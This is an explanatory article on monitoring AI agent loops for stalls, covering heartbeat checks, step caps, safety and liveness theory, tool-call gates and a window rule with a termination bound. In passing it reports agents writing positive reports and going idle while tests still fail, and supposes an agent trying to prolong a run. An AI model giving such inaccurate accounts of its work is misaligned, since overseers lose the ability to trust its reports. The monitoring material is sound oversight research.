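# Progress and Liveness Monitoring for Agent Loops: Detecting Stalled Runs and Non-Terminating Plans

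## What is a stalled agent run?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands, searching the web or clicking through a website. It receives the result of each action and chooses the next, usually without a person approving each one. Most runs end on their own, whether or not the agent succeeds. Others continue without making progress. The agent may repeat the same command, wait for a job that has already died, or keep taking actions that don't advance the task.

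A stalled run is one that has not ended but has made no progress, on some chosen measure, for longer than a set window of steps or time. Progress monitoring means detecting this from outside the run, early enough to save money or rescue the work. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the measure and the window.

### The loop and its endings

A language model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, does the rest. The harness sends the model the task and the record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, typically a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments, such as the command to run or the file to read. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the record, and decides whether to call the model again.

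A step is one turn of this loop. A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the first model call until it ends or something stops it. The trace is the record of the run's steps so far, and a monitor is a process that reads the trace during the run and can raise an alarm.

Suppose the task is to repair a program in which 12 tests fail. The run can end in any of these ways:

- The model replies without calling a tool, and the harness treats the reply ("All tests pass now") as the final answer.
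- The model calls a special "finish" tool.
- The harness, or some other program outside the agent, runs the tests itself and ends the run once they all pass.
- The run hits a cap on steps, time or money.

A final reply and a finish call both depend on the model's own judgment that it is done, which may be wrong. Harnesses often combine several stopping conditions. In *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in several languages, a run ends when the agent emits a finish action, reaches 30 steps, or repeats an identical action several times in a row, which the harness converts into a "got stuck" signal. This repetition check is a crude progress monitor.

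Agents work by looping, so a loop is not in itself a defect. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of endless loops in agent software, treats a loop as faulty when no turn limit, timeout, retry limit or budget effectively bounds it. But a run that is effectively bounded can still waste all the turns, time, retries or budget it is allowed.

### Kinds of stall

The simplest kind of stall is a hung tool call. The agent in the repair example starts the program's web server to test it, and the command never returns. No step completes, and the trace stops growing. The harness is waiting for the tool, and the model is not running.

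Idle waiting looks different in the trace. Suppose the agent sends the tests to a remote machine and checks every minute whether they have finished, but the machine has crashed and its status will stay "queued" forever. Each check completes and does no harm. The same checks would be the right thing to do if the machine were merely slow, so nothing in the trace up to that point distinguishes a crashed machine from a slow one.

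Exact repetition is the easiest kind of stall to measure, because a few lines of code can detect it. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted an agent as repeating itself when it called the same tool with the same arguments for three or more consecutive turns, and found this in 12.4% of the samples from a system it calls Model F. In one sample, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" into a terminal session three times. The repetition often seemed to come just before the agent gave up.

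That count compares the calls but not their results. If the terminal was running a text adventure, as the line seems to suggest, three such commands could move the player through three rooms. Repetition is a failure when the repeated action returns the same observation and so adds no information. Arguments matter too. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) counts calls as repeats only when their arguments are byte-identical, so it is not triggered by an agent that reads a long file page by page, using the same tool with a new starting point each time.

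An agent can also repeat itself in its reasoning. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between consecutive passages of reasoning, and called the reasoning stagnant when the index exceeded 75%. The index is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Stagnant reasoning was the main failure of another system, Model E, which returned to the same plan after that plan had failed. In the study's example, the agent said in two identical turns that it was giving up, but the run continued.

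A counter of consecutive identical calls does not detect an agent that alternates between two actions. For example, an agent might change a setting to make one test pass, which breaks a second test, and then change it back to fix the second, which breaks the first again. Each call differs from the one before it, so the counter never exceeds one, and the agent can continue until the budget runs out.

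A stall is harder still to identify when the agent's actions vary but lead nowhere. The agent reads a new file, searches for a new error message, installs a new package and writes new notes, but 12 tests still fail. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) accounts for this in a prompt that has a language model label the stuck steps in a trace. The prompt defines "stuck" to include loops and also an agent that "failed to make meaningful progress for several steps". A person or a model still has to judge what counts as "meaningful". For runs that are not stuck, the prompt supplies a standard summary to the effect that the agent completed the task successfully. This conflates avoiding a stall with succeeding, since an agent that submits a wrong answer after five quick steps has failed without stalling.

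### Going idle too early

An agent can also stall by stopping before its task is done. For example, it might write a positive report and wait for input while three of the 12 tests are still failing. Whether this counts as a stall depends on what determines that a run is over. If the harness treats any reply without a tool call as final, the run has ended in failure. If something outside the agent has to confirm the end, the run is still open and has stalled.

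Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, built a monitor that keeps the run open in this way. Their agent had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. A contract fixed which inputs the agent could use, how the evaluation worked and when the search could stop. The monitor launches the agent and controls its terminal, so it can type further instructions at any time. It waits until an evaluation has finished and the result files are present and stable, then sends a summary of the evidence to a judge, a separate language model. The judge reports whether the agent has met the contract and whether to intervene. The monitor then sends nothing, sends a correction, or reopens the run with an instruction to continue. A run counts as finished only when this outer loop records a terminal status, so the agent's own final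 report does not end it.

Srinivasan and Paragiri report that the most common stall is an agent returning to idle as though its work were complete, though they give no count. They argue that this stall should be handled from outside the agent, because a prompt has no further effect once the agent has stopped. They did try improving the prompt with a paragraph telling the agent to draw on mechanisms from other fields. The agent combined ideas earlier in the run but still stopped after one shallow pass.

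The paper describes two logged cases in which the monitor refused to let the agent stop. In one, it sent the agent back to try untested combinations, then certified a cautious result that kept the original model. In the other, it blocked a stop at a candidate whose score was within noise of the baseline. The design can therefore make an agent search longer, but it is less clear whether the longer search improves the result, since the first run still ended with the baseline as its answer. The paper leaves measuring how often the loop changes an outcome to future work. The judge and the agent both ran on GPT-5.5, so the judge's advantage came from its position rather than greater ability. Reopening a run can also collide with the agent's own shutdown, which leaves the run scientifically complete but without a certificate.

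### Activity and progress

The simplest check a monitor can make is whether anything is happening at all. A heartbeat is a small signal that a process sends at regular intervals. If the signals stop, the process has probably crashed or frozen. Checking whether a log file is growing gives much the same information without requiring a special signal.

One working example is *ProgressWatch*, a component of Bernstein, a tool that launches command-line agents. It decides whether an agent is "stuck or just thinking" by checking the agent's session log, every 30 seconds by default. If the file's size or modification time has increased, the agent counts as making progress. After 120 seconds without a change, ProgressWatch records a stall, and after 300 seconds it returns a verdict to kill the agent, which the main program acts on. So far it covers only Claude agents. For other agents, Bernstein checks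 only whether the process has exited, which generally misses stalls because a stalled process is usually still running.

*ProgressWatch* is useful, but its name is misleading because it only shows that a process is alive. It catches hung calls and agents that have gone idle at their prompts, but misses nearly every other kind of stall. An agent that types "HEAD NORTH" all afternoon keeps adding to its log, and so does one that alternates between two settings or reads aimlessly through a code base. The test also flags runs that are working. A six-minute build that writes nothing to the session log appears stalled, and passes the threshold for killing a minute before it would have finished.

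Progress has to be a change in the state of the task, such as a fall in the number of failing tests from 12 to nine. Even a measure of task state can mislead. In the clearest of Srinivasan and Paragiri's runs, two candidate formulas scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference within noise. The higher-scoring one cut accuracy in the boreal forests by 0.086, while the other cut it by only 0.004. The average over all regions hid this loss, so a monitor that tracked only the average would have ranked the worse candidate higher. The judge rejected that candidate based on the regional figures.

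### Why a cap is a poor detector

A limit on steps is a poor way to tell good runs from bad ones. It can stop a long run that is still making progress, and it lets a stalled run continue until it reaches the limit. It is still useful because it requires no understanding of the task and guarantees that the run ends as long as steps keep completing. The step count doesn't rise during a hung call, so a harness also needs a time limit.

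In the repair task with a cap of 200 steps, an agent that fixes one test every 20 steps needs 240 steps to fix all 12, so the cap stops it with two tests left. Another agent makes its last progress at step 12 and then repeats itself for the remaining 188 steps. Raising the cap to 400 lets the first agent finish but increases the second agent's wasted steps to 388. In general, a run that stalls at step *s* under a cap of *N* wastes *N* − *s* steps, so any increase in the cap to help long, productive runs adds the same number of wasted steps to a stalled run. No value of *N* avoids this tradeoff, because a step count doesn't measure whether the agent is fixing tests.

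A monitor could instead require the number of failing tests to reach a new low within every 30 steps, unless the run ends. The agent that got stuck at step 12 would then trigger an alarm at step 42, whatever the cap, and the steady agent would run to the end. An agent that needs 35 steps for one difficult test would trigger a false alarm, which is an alarm on a run that would have succeeded if left alone. But the number of steps wasted on each stalled run would depend on the 30-step window rather than on the longest run anyone wants to allow.

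Hitting a cap also doesn't show why a run failed to finish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, limits the time and tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) available to its test runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff then check whether the model had enough tokens. Without such a check, a run that failed because the model lacked the ability could look the same in the results as one that needed another hour.

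All this matters more as tasks get longer, because the caps have to rise with them. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays an account of the update in The Information, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but such a task could still mean a run of many hours. Many long attempts also fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working alone, completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Not all of the rest will have been stalls, but those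 that were could have used their whole allowance if only a cap was there to stop them. The median researcher at OpenAI was already using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices.

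## Why can a monitor not simply require that a run finish?

A monitor cannot tell just by watching a run that it will never end, so it cannot use that as its rule for raising an alarm. However many steps an agent has taken without finishing, it might finish on the next one. Computer scientists worked out decades ago which requirements can be settled by observing a run for a finite time, and their results apply to agents with little change.

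### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport first divided the requirements on a program into two types in 1977, according to Liu and Stoller (2020), in *Assurance of Distributed Algorithms and Systems*. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider later replaced "good" and "bad" with a test on traces, which Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, restate along these lines:

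- A requirement is a safety property if every trace that violates it does so within some finite number of steps, after which no continuation can repair the violation.
- A requirement is a liveness property if every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it.

The definitions apply to infinite traces because they have to cover runs that never end. They also cover a run that ends if we treat it as staying in its final state forever.

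For the agent that has to repair a program with 12 failing tests, "the agent never edits a test file" is a safety property. If the agent breaks this rule, the trace up to that edit proves the violation, whatever happens next. "The run eventually ends" is a liveness property. Any unfinished trace could continue with the agent fixing the remaining tests and stopping, so no unfinished trace proves that the run will go on forever.

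The continuation may be very unlikely, as long as it is possible. An agent that has typed the same command 900 times could still type something else on the 901st. With outside knowledge of the system, a monitor can sometimes determine that a run will never finish. For example, if a deterministic program with no outside input returns to exactly the state it was in before, it will repeat itself forever. That argument seldom applies to an agent, because the record sent to the model usually grows at every step and the model's replies usually involve random sampling.

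A more sophisticated monitor would not help either, because no amount of computing power can supply the missing information about the future. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023), in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, explain the difference between safety and liveness with an imaginary "ghost monitor", which reads a trace one observation at a time and always tracks exactly which verdicts are still possible. The ghost monitor can rule out "satisfied" after finitely many observations when a trace violates a safety property, but it can never do so for a liveness property.

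A monitor can detect a violation if the requirement includes a deadline. "The run ends within 200 steps" is false if the run is still open after step 200, and nothing that happens later can make it true. This makes it a safety property, even though it resembles "the run eventually ends". Requirements that something good happen before a stated limit are called bounded liveness.

### "True", "false" and "not yet known"

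A monitor that reads an unfinished trace needs a way to report that the question is still open. Amjad and colleagues analyse a three-verdict scheme that Andreas Bauer and colleagues introduced for monitoring. The verdict is "true" if every continuation of the trace satisfies the requirement, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "?" otherwise. Amjad and colleagues interpret "?" as meaning only that the trace so far justifies neither "true" nor "false", rather than as a third truth value.

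A monitor can compute its verdicts by rewriting the requirement after each step as whatever still has to happen. If the requirement is "the run ends within 30 steps", then after one step without an ending it becomes "the run ends within 29 more steps". If the run is still open after the 30th step, the remaining requirement is impossible and the verdict is "false". But if the requirement is "the run eventually ends", it stays the same after every step without an ending, so the verdict never becomes "false". Amjad and colleagues prove that this method gives the right verdicts, provided that the monitor can recognise when the remaining requirement has become impossible or certain to hold.

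For some requirements, a monitor can never reach either verdict. Suppose an agent runs continuously and must eventually answer every request. After any finite trace, the agent might leave some future request unanswered forever, which would violate the rule, or it might answer every request, which would satisfy it. Since both outcomes always remain possible, the verdict stays "?". The table shows how a deadline affects what a monitor can establish.

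| Requirement | Can a monitor confirm it? | Can a monitor refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never edits a test file | Not while the run is open | Yes, at the first such edit |
| The run eventually ends | Yes, when it ends | No |
| The run ends within 200 steps | Yes, when it ends | Yes, after step 200 |
| An always-on agent eventually answers every request | No | No |
| An always-on agent answers every request within 20 steps | No | Yes, once a request has waited longer than 20 steps |

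A monitor also can't always derive the verdict on a compound requirement from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first step, "the agent eventually calls a tool, or it eventually takes a step without calling one" is already certain to hold, but the verdict on each half is still "?", so two unknowns joined by "or" can give "true", although they usually give another unknown.

### Splitting a requirement in two

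Most requirements that people care about, such as "the agent makes all 12 tests pass without ever editing a test file", mix safety with liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a requirement can always be split into a safety part, which a monitor can refute, and a liveness part, which it can't.

Let *P* be the set of traces that satisfy the requirement. Let *S* be the set of traces that no finite observation can exclude from *P*, which makes *S* a safety property. Let *L* contain every trace in *P* and every trace outside *S*. A trace in both *S* and *L* must be in *P*, so the intersection of *S* and *L* is *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite trace has a continuation in *L*. If a finite trace has a continuation in *P*, that continuation is also in *L*. If it has none, a finite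 observation has already excluded *P*, so every continuation lies outside *S* and is therefore in *L*. Amjad and colleagues prove the dual of this theorem, take complements to recover the original, and check the proof by computer.

In the repair example, the safety part is the ban on editing test files, and the liveness part is the requirement that the tests eventually pass. The property "the run eventually ends" gives a monitor nothing to check, because its safety part, *S*, contains every trace.

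The two parts also need different methods of proof. Henzinger and colleagues note that invariants, conditions that hold at every step, are enough for the safety part. The liveness part needs more complex methods, such as ranking functions. A ranking function assigns each state of a program a value that keeps falling and can't fall forever, so the program must eventually stop. A window rule uses a similar idea for its potential, but it sets a deadline for each new low instead of requiring a proof that the value will fall.

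### What a monitor can force

A monitor can do more than report. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program and halt it just before it breaks a rule, and showed in 2000 that they can enforce only safety properties. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this result to agents that call tools. Ray's monitor is a gate that inspects each tool call and either allows or blocks it before it takes effect. The gate has to meet two demands:

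- Soundness: whatever the agent proposes, the actions that go through never violate the policy.
- Transparency: if the agent's proposed actions already comply, the gate changes none of them.

Ray proves that a gate can meet both demands exactly when the policy is a safety property and a program can decide whether a given finite trace is still free of violations. The second condition matters because some safety properties have violations that no program can reliably recognise. The proof excludes policies that no trace satisfies.

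A step cap meets both demands for the policy "the run takes at most 200 steps". But the user cares about the policy "the agent repairs the program". Stopping the run at step 200 saves money but leaves the tests failing.

A monitor that can do more than allow or block actions can enforce more rules. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described edit automata, which can hold back an action and insert it later. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton holds each payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then releases both. If the agent never confirms, the payment is never released, so the rule still holds. A gate that can only allow or block can't take the money back if it allows the payment and no confirmation follows. If it blocks the payment instead, it interferes with any agent that was about to confirm.

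Holding actions back is awkward with a language model, though, because the model normally reads the result of each action before it chooses the next. An agent that is waiting for a payment receipt may never issue the confirmation that would release the payment. To let the agent continue, the monitor would have to invent a receipt for a payment that hasn't happened.

Refusing actions can still achieve a great deal if the agent is active. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026), agents carried out projects such as a procurement, in which a user asked for the steps one at a time, sometimes out of order or more than once. With only the conversation to go on and no step-by-step reasoning at each turn, the open model Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of episodes under strict scoring. Instructions at each turn from a program that tracked the state of the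 project raised this to 84%, and a gate that also refused wrong steps raised it to 98%. When the model reasoned step by step at each turn, the gap between the instructions and the gate was no longer significant. The gate stopped the agent from repeating finished steps or carrying out cancelled ones, but it couldn't supply a step that the agent had left out. In a further test, a program with no memory that attempted every requested step scored 100% behind a gate that had the correct state. A stalled agent, however, may attempt nothing that the gate could refuse.

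A monitor can also insert instructions or actions into a run. Srinivasan and Paragiri's monitor gives new instructions to an agent that has stopped too early, but the agent may still do nothing useful with them. The harness can insert the missing action directly if it is simple enough for the harness to perform, such as sending a confirmation, but it cannot insert a result such as "all 12 tests pass".

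### Agents that are meant to keep running

Some agents, such as those that triage bug reports or answer a support inbox, are supposed to run until someone switches them off, so a monitor should not require them to finish within *N* steps. The requirement should instead be that the agent deals with each request, which a monitor can check if every request has a deadline. The monitor starts a timer when a request arrives, cancels it when the agent responds, and raises an alarm if the timer expires.

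The deadline has to apply to each request separately. Henzinger and colleagues compare several measures of response time over an infinite trace. A monitor can refute "the longest response time is at most *v*" as soon as one request has waited longer than *v*. It can never refute an upper or lower bound on the long-run average, because later requests can still move the average to any value. An operator who promises an average response time can check the average over the last 100 requests, but that is again a bounded requirement.

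Run-time checkers for ordinary distributed systems take the same approach. Liu and Stoller built one that intercepts the messages sent between machines, along with their times, and tests both safety and liveness requirements. It tests liveness only within stated time limits because, they say, any execution of a practical system is finite.

### A likelihood instead of a verdict

A monitor doesn't need a deadline if it doesn't have to give verdicts. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a monitor for requirements of the form "*S* happens again and again, forever", where *S* is some event or set of states. The running example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that can reach a room only if its door keeps opening. The robot doesn't know which doors will keep opening, so it has to learn this from what it has seen.

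The monitor keeps a score *w*, which starts at 1, and a decay rate α between 0 and 1. It updates them after each observation:

- If *S* has just happened, it resets *w* to 1 and multiplies α by a constant λ between 0 and 1.
- If *S* has not happened, it multiplies *w* by 1 − α.

The score therefore drops during a gap and recovers at the next occurrence. Each occurrence also makes the score fall more slowly in later gaps. If α starts at 0.2 and λ is 0.5, then α is 0.1 after the first occurrence, and a gap of five steps lowers the score to 0.59. After the fifth occurrence α is 0.00625, and a gap of the same length lowers the score only to 0.97.

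Krishna and colleagues prove that the score converges to 1 if *S* keeps happening and to 0 if it stops for good. The proof assumes that, if *S* keeps happening, the gaps between occurrences never exceed some fixed length. Nobody has to know that length, and an extension of the proof allows gaps that grow more slowly than exponentially. The robot's strategy also depends on the assumption that its own behaviour doesn't affect which doors keep opening. A support agent could break the equivalent assumption if its slow replies drove customers away and requests stopped coming.

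Whether the score converges depends on the infinite future, but an operator needs to act now. Raising an alarm when the score falls below a threshold makes that possible, but it brings back the deadline in another form. The longer an agent has worked well, the longer the monitor takes to detect that it has broken down. With the numbers above and a threshold of 0.5, the monitor allows a gap of six steps after the first occurrence of *S* and raises an alarm on the seventh. If *S* stops for good after the fifth occurrence, the alarm comes 111 steps later, and if it stops after the tenth, the alarm comes 3,549 steps later. A value of λ closer to 1 slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

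The method also fits only agents that are meant to keep running. An agent with 12 failing tests can bring the number of failures to a new low at most 12 times, so even a successful run cannot satisfy "new lows keep happening forever". Krishna and colleagues report that their strategy identified the right set of recurring events within a few hundred steps on all their benchmarks, but these were games on graphs. Nobody appears to have tried the monitor on a language-model agent.

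### Liveness in formal models of agents

Researchers have begun to write down liveness properties for agent systems. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) models a "host agent" that takes a user's request, splits it into subtasks and passes them to other agents and tools. Some of its liveness properties require that every user prompt eventually receives a response, that the host eventually starts every subtask in its plan, and that each started subtask eventually produces a result. Two further properties, listed under fairness, require that calls to other agents and to tools do not stay pending indefinitely.

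These properties describe the absence of stalls quite well. For instance, a tool call that never returns violates the requirement that every subtask produces a result. But the properties are written for formal verification, in which a program examines every behaviour that a model of the system allows. A monitor that watches a single run could not refute any of them as they stand, because each has the form "whenever this happens, that eventually follows", and the verdict stays at "?" for as long as the system might still respond. A timeout on each call would make the properties refutable.

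*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that checks requirements of this form while an agent runs but can't fail them until the end. It compiles rules about tool calls into small automata that read the trace. Suppose a rule requires the agent to notify the customer after issuing a refund. Once the agent issues a refund, the rule is "active", meaning that a duty may be outstanding but nothing has permanently broken the rule. ContrAgent blocks an action only when the violation is permanent, so it lets the agent carry on. If the session ends without a notification, the rule fails.

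This catches a run that ends early with a duty undone, but not a stalled run, because the session stays open and the duty stays pending. Xiao and colleagues prove that checking during the run and checking afterwards give the same answer when the rule is a safety property and its assumptions about the environment hold. ContrAgent can also count tool calls and tokens, so an operator could add a limit on either to turn an open-ended duty into one that can fail during the run.

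### The price of a bound

Requiring a run to end within *N* steps is stricter than requiring it to end eventually, because whatever *N* an operator chooses, some run would have ended at step *N* + 1. A run that eventually ends does so after some finite number of steps, but nobody knows that number beforehand. In Ray's terms, a monitor that stops runs at step *N* is transparent for the bounded policy but not for the original one, because it interferes with runs that would have finished.

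Designers of distributed systems have long faced a similar problem. Programs on several machines often have to agree on a value, such as whether a customer has paid. Liu and Stoller point out that good algorithms for this, such as Paxos, guarantee that the machines never decide on different values but can't guarantee that they ever reach a decision. When messages can take arbitrarily long and even one machine may crash, no algorithm can guarantee both. In practice, a machine has to stop waiting for another at some point, and sometimes the other machine was only slow.

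A monitor can detect with certainty that an agent's run has exceeded its bound, but this is only evidence that the run would have failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how long successful runs of that kind take, which has to be measured, and on whether the bound applies to the whole run or only to the wait for each new low.

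## How does a monitor require that a potential fall within a window?

Ranking functions, which are almost as old as the electronic computer, are used to prove that a program's loop must end. The window rule adapts them to agents, whose progress a monitor can check only as it happens.

### Ranking functions

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is a loop that provably ends. It repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal. From 12 and 8 it goes to 4 and 8, then to 4 and 4, so the answer is 4. The sum of the two numbers falls from 20 to 12 to 8. Each subtraction lowers the sum by at least one, and both numbers stay positive, so the subtractions must stop. *Methods for Proving Termination*, a set of lecture slides from Tel Aviv University, describes the general method as finding a measure that decreases with each iteration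 and cannot decrease forever.

The sum in this example is a ranking function. Alan Turing described the idea in a June 1949 talk at Cambridge, reproduced in Leroy's *How can we reason about software?* (2021). He asked programmers to help the person checking a program confirm that it ends by naming a quantity that decreases continually and vanishes when the machine stops. His example computed factorials by repeated addition, using an outer loop that counted *r* up to *n* and an inner loop that counted *s* up to *r*. Turing's quantity had three parts, *n* − *r*, then *r* − *s*, then a number *k* that marked the current position in the flowchart. He compared the parts in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary, so a fall in *n* − *r* counted as a fall even if *r* − *s* rose. He needed this ordering because the inner loop starts again each time the outer loop advances.

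Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, turned this into a general method. The values can come from any well-ordered set, an ordered set in which no sequence can decrease forever. The programmer attaches an expression to each connection in the flowchart and shows that every command lowers its value. Checking each command separately is then enough to prove that the program ends. According to Floyd, the most obvious expression is the number of steps left or an upper bound on it. Turing had already noted that such a quantity also gives an estimate of the running time.

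Current papers, such as *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), usually require a well-founded order instead. Such an order also rules out endless descent, but it allows some pairs of values to be incomparable. The whole numbers from zero upwards satisfy both definitions.

### From every step to every window

Requiring a fall at every step is awkward even for ordinary programs. Turing's measure includes *k* only so that something counts down while *r* and *s* stay the same. Floyd's proof for a division program pads its measure in a similar way. Toccata's *Program proofs from Floyd's "Assigning Meanings to Programs" (1967)* redoes Floyd's proof for modern verification software and drops the padding, because the measure only has to fall once per pass through the loop, not at each statement inside it.

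An agent needs much more slack than that. It may read four files and run two searches before an edit repairs a test, and the next test may take twice as long. Nor is there any proof that the repair will come. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) has this problem with a loop in which a critic reviews successive drafts. The paper discards a claim of contraction, meaning that the drafts provably draw closer together. It keeps a conjecture that the distance it measures doesn't grow on average, and its proof that the loop ends relies on an unconditional cap on the number of rounds.

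A monitor can do better than a bare cap, because it can test for the fall as the run goes along. The window rule is:

*Whenever the potential is* v *and the run is unfinished, then within* W *steps the potential must go below* v *or the run must end.*

With *W* = 1, this is the condition that Turing and Floyd imposed. ContrAgent, the contract checker built by Xiao and colleagues, can use a window of one for simple duties. Once the trigger occurs, the monitor rejects any next action other than the required response. An agent can send a notification in one step, but it can rarely repair a program in one.

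Like any deadline, the window will flag some runs that would have finished. A famous puzzle in the Tel Aviv slides gives a severe example. The procedure starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and stops at 1. From 27, the number climbs as high as 9,232, first drops below 27 on the 96th pass, and reaches 1 on the 111th. A monitor with a window of 50 would have raised an alarm less than halfway through.

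### What the monitor has to store

A monitor needs only one timer to check this rule, even though each step opens a new window with its own value that the potential must fall below. One timer is enough because the rule is equivalent to requiring the potential to reach a new lowest value within every *W* steps, unless the run ends.

The window rule implies the simpler one. When the potential reaches a new low of *v*, the window rule requires a value below *v* within *W* steps, and the first such value is the next new low.

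For the other direction, take any step *t*, and let *r* be the step of the latest low at or before *t*. The simpler rule requires another low by step *r* + *W*, which is no later than *t* + *W*. That low is below every earlier value, including the value at *t*, so it also satisfies the window that opened at *t*. The two rules also raise their alarms at the same step, because the window that opens at the latest low runs out first.

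The monitor therefore stores only the best value so far and the number of steps since it occurred:

1. Before the first step, set *best* to the starting potential and *count* to 0.
2. After each step, if the run has ended, stop monitoring.
3. Otherwise measure the potential. If it is below *best*, set *best* to the new value and *count* to 0.
4. If it is not below *best*, add 1 to *count*. If *count* has reached *W*, raise an alarm.

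A value equal to *best* doesn't count as progress. If it did, an agent could hold the potential level forever without an alarm.

Measuring the potential may be slow, for example if it means running a large test suite. The monitor can then measure every fourth step and add 4 to the count whenever there is no new low, as long as *W* is a multiple of 4. However, it will miss any low that appears and disappears between two measurements. A window in minutes works the same way as one in steps, and also covers hung tool calls.

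### Why every run ends or raises an alarm

Suppose the potential is a whole number that starts at *V*₀ and can't go below zero. Then every run ends or raises an alarm within (*V*₀ + 1) · *W* steps.

The proof relies on there being at most *V*₀ new lows, since each is a whole number between 0 and *V*₀ − 1 and is smaller than the one before it. Without an alarm, the first low comes within *W* steps of the start and each later one within *W* steps of the previous one, so the last comes no later than step *V*₀ · *W*. The run then has at most *W* more steps before it ends or the count of steps without a new low reaches *W*, for a total of at most *V*₀ · *W* + *W*.

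The proof makes no assumption about the agent. The model can act randomly, make mistakes or try to prolong the run, and the potential can rise any number of times and by any amount. The bound requires only that the potential be a whole number that can't go below zero and that steps keep completing.

No smaller bound holds in general. An agent that lowers the potential by one at the end of every window, reaches zero at step *V*₀ · *W* and then fails to stop will trigger an alarm at exactly (*V*₀ + 1) · *W*. If the harness ends the run as soon as the potential is zero, the bound drops to *V*₀ · *W*.

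The bound also tightens during the run. If the potential reaches a new low of *b* at step *r*, then by the same argument the run ends or the monitor raises an alarm by step *r* + (*b* + 1) · *W*. Any alarm comes exactly *W* steps after the last new low, however large *V*₀ is.

### Twelve failing tests

For the agent that has to repair a program with 12 failing tests, suppose the potential is the number of failing tests, which may or may not be a good choice. The window is 8 steps instead of the earlier 30 so that the whole trace fits in a table.

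| Step | Failing tests | Best so far | Steps since best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| 6 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| 7 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| 8 | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| 12 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| 13 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 14 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 15 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 16 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
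| 17 | 9 | 9 | 8 (alarm) |

The agent reads for two steps and fixes one test at step 3. At step 4 it rewrites a function that much of the program uses, which breaks three passing tests and brings the number of failures to 14. The monitor allows this because the agent has until step 11 to get below 11 failures. The agent updates the code that calls the function and reaches nine failures at step 9, two steps before the deadline.

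The agent then gets stuck on a change to a configuration file that repairs one test but breaks two others. It undoes the change, then tries the same change again. The potential alternates between 9 and 10 and never falls below 9, so the count reaches 8 at step 17 and the monitor raises an alarm.

Before the run, the operator knew only that the run would end or the monitor would raise an alarm within (12 + 1) · 8 = 104 steps. After step 9, the bound fell to 9 + (9 + 1) · 8 = 89. The alarm came much sooner than either bound. A plain cap of 104 steps would give the same worst case, but it would let this agent keep toggling the configuration file for another 87 steps.

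### Potentials with fractions

The proof fails if the potential can take fractional values. Suppose an agent is speeding up a program that takes 10 seconds to run, and the potential is the running time. The agent gets it down to 9.5 seconds, then 9.25, then 9.125, halving the improvement each time. Every step sets a new low but the time never reaches 9 seconds, so the run can go on forever without an alarm, even with a window of one. This is possible because, as Li and colleagues state, the ordinary "less than" relation is well-founded on the natural numbers but not on the fractions or the real numbers.

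The descent would eventually have to stop, because computers store only finitely many fractions. But the usual 64-bit format has more than four billion billion values between 0 and 1, so this limit is too high to be useful in practice.

The remedy is to ignore small improvements. The operator picks a minimum fall *d*, and a new low counts only if it is at least *d* below the last low that counted. A potential that starts at *V*₀ can have at most ⌊*V*₀/*d*⌋ such falls, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. By the earlier argument, the run ends or the monitor raises an alarm within (⌊*V*₀/*d*⌋ + 1) · *W* steps. With *V*₀ = 10 seconds, *d* = 0.5 and *W* = 8, the bound is 168 steps. In the halving example, only the fall to 9.5 seconds counts, so the monitor raises the alarm at step 9.

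The monitor has to compare each value with the last low that counted as progress, not with the lowest value seen. Suppose the time starts at 10 seconds and falls by 0.2 seconds per step. After three steps it is 9.4 seconds, which is far enough below 10 to count. If the monitor lowered its reference to 9.8 and then 9.6, it would measure each fall as only 0.2 seconds, which is too small to count, and it would raise an alarm even though the agent was making steady progress.

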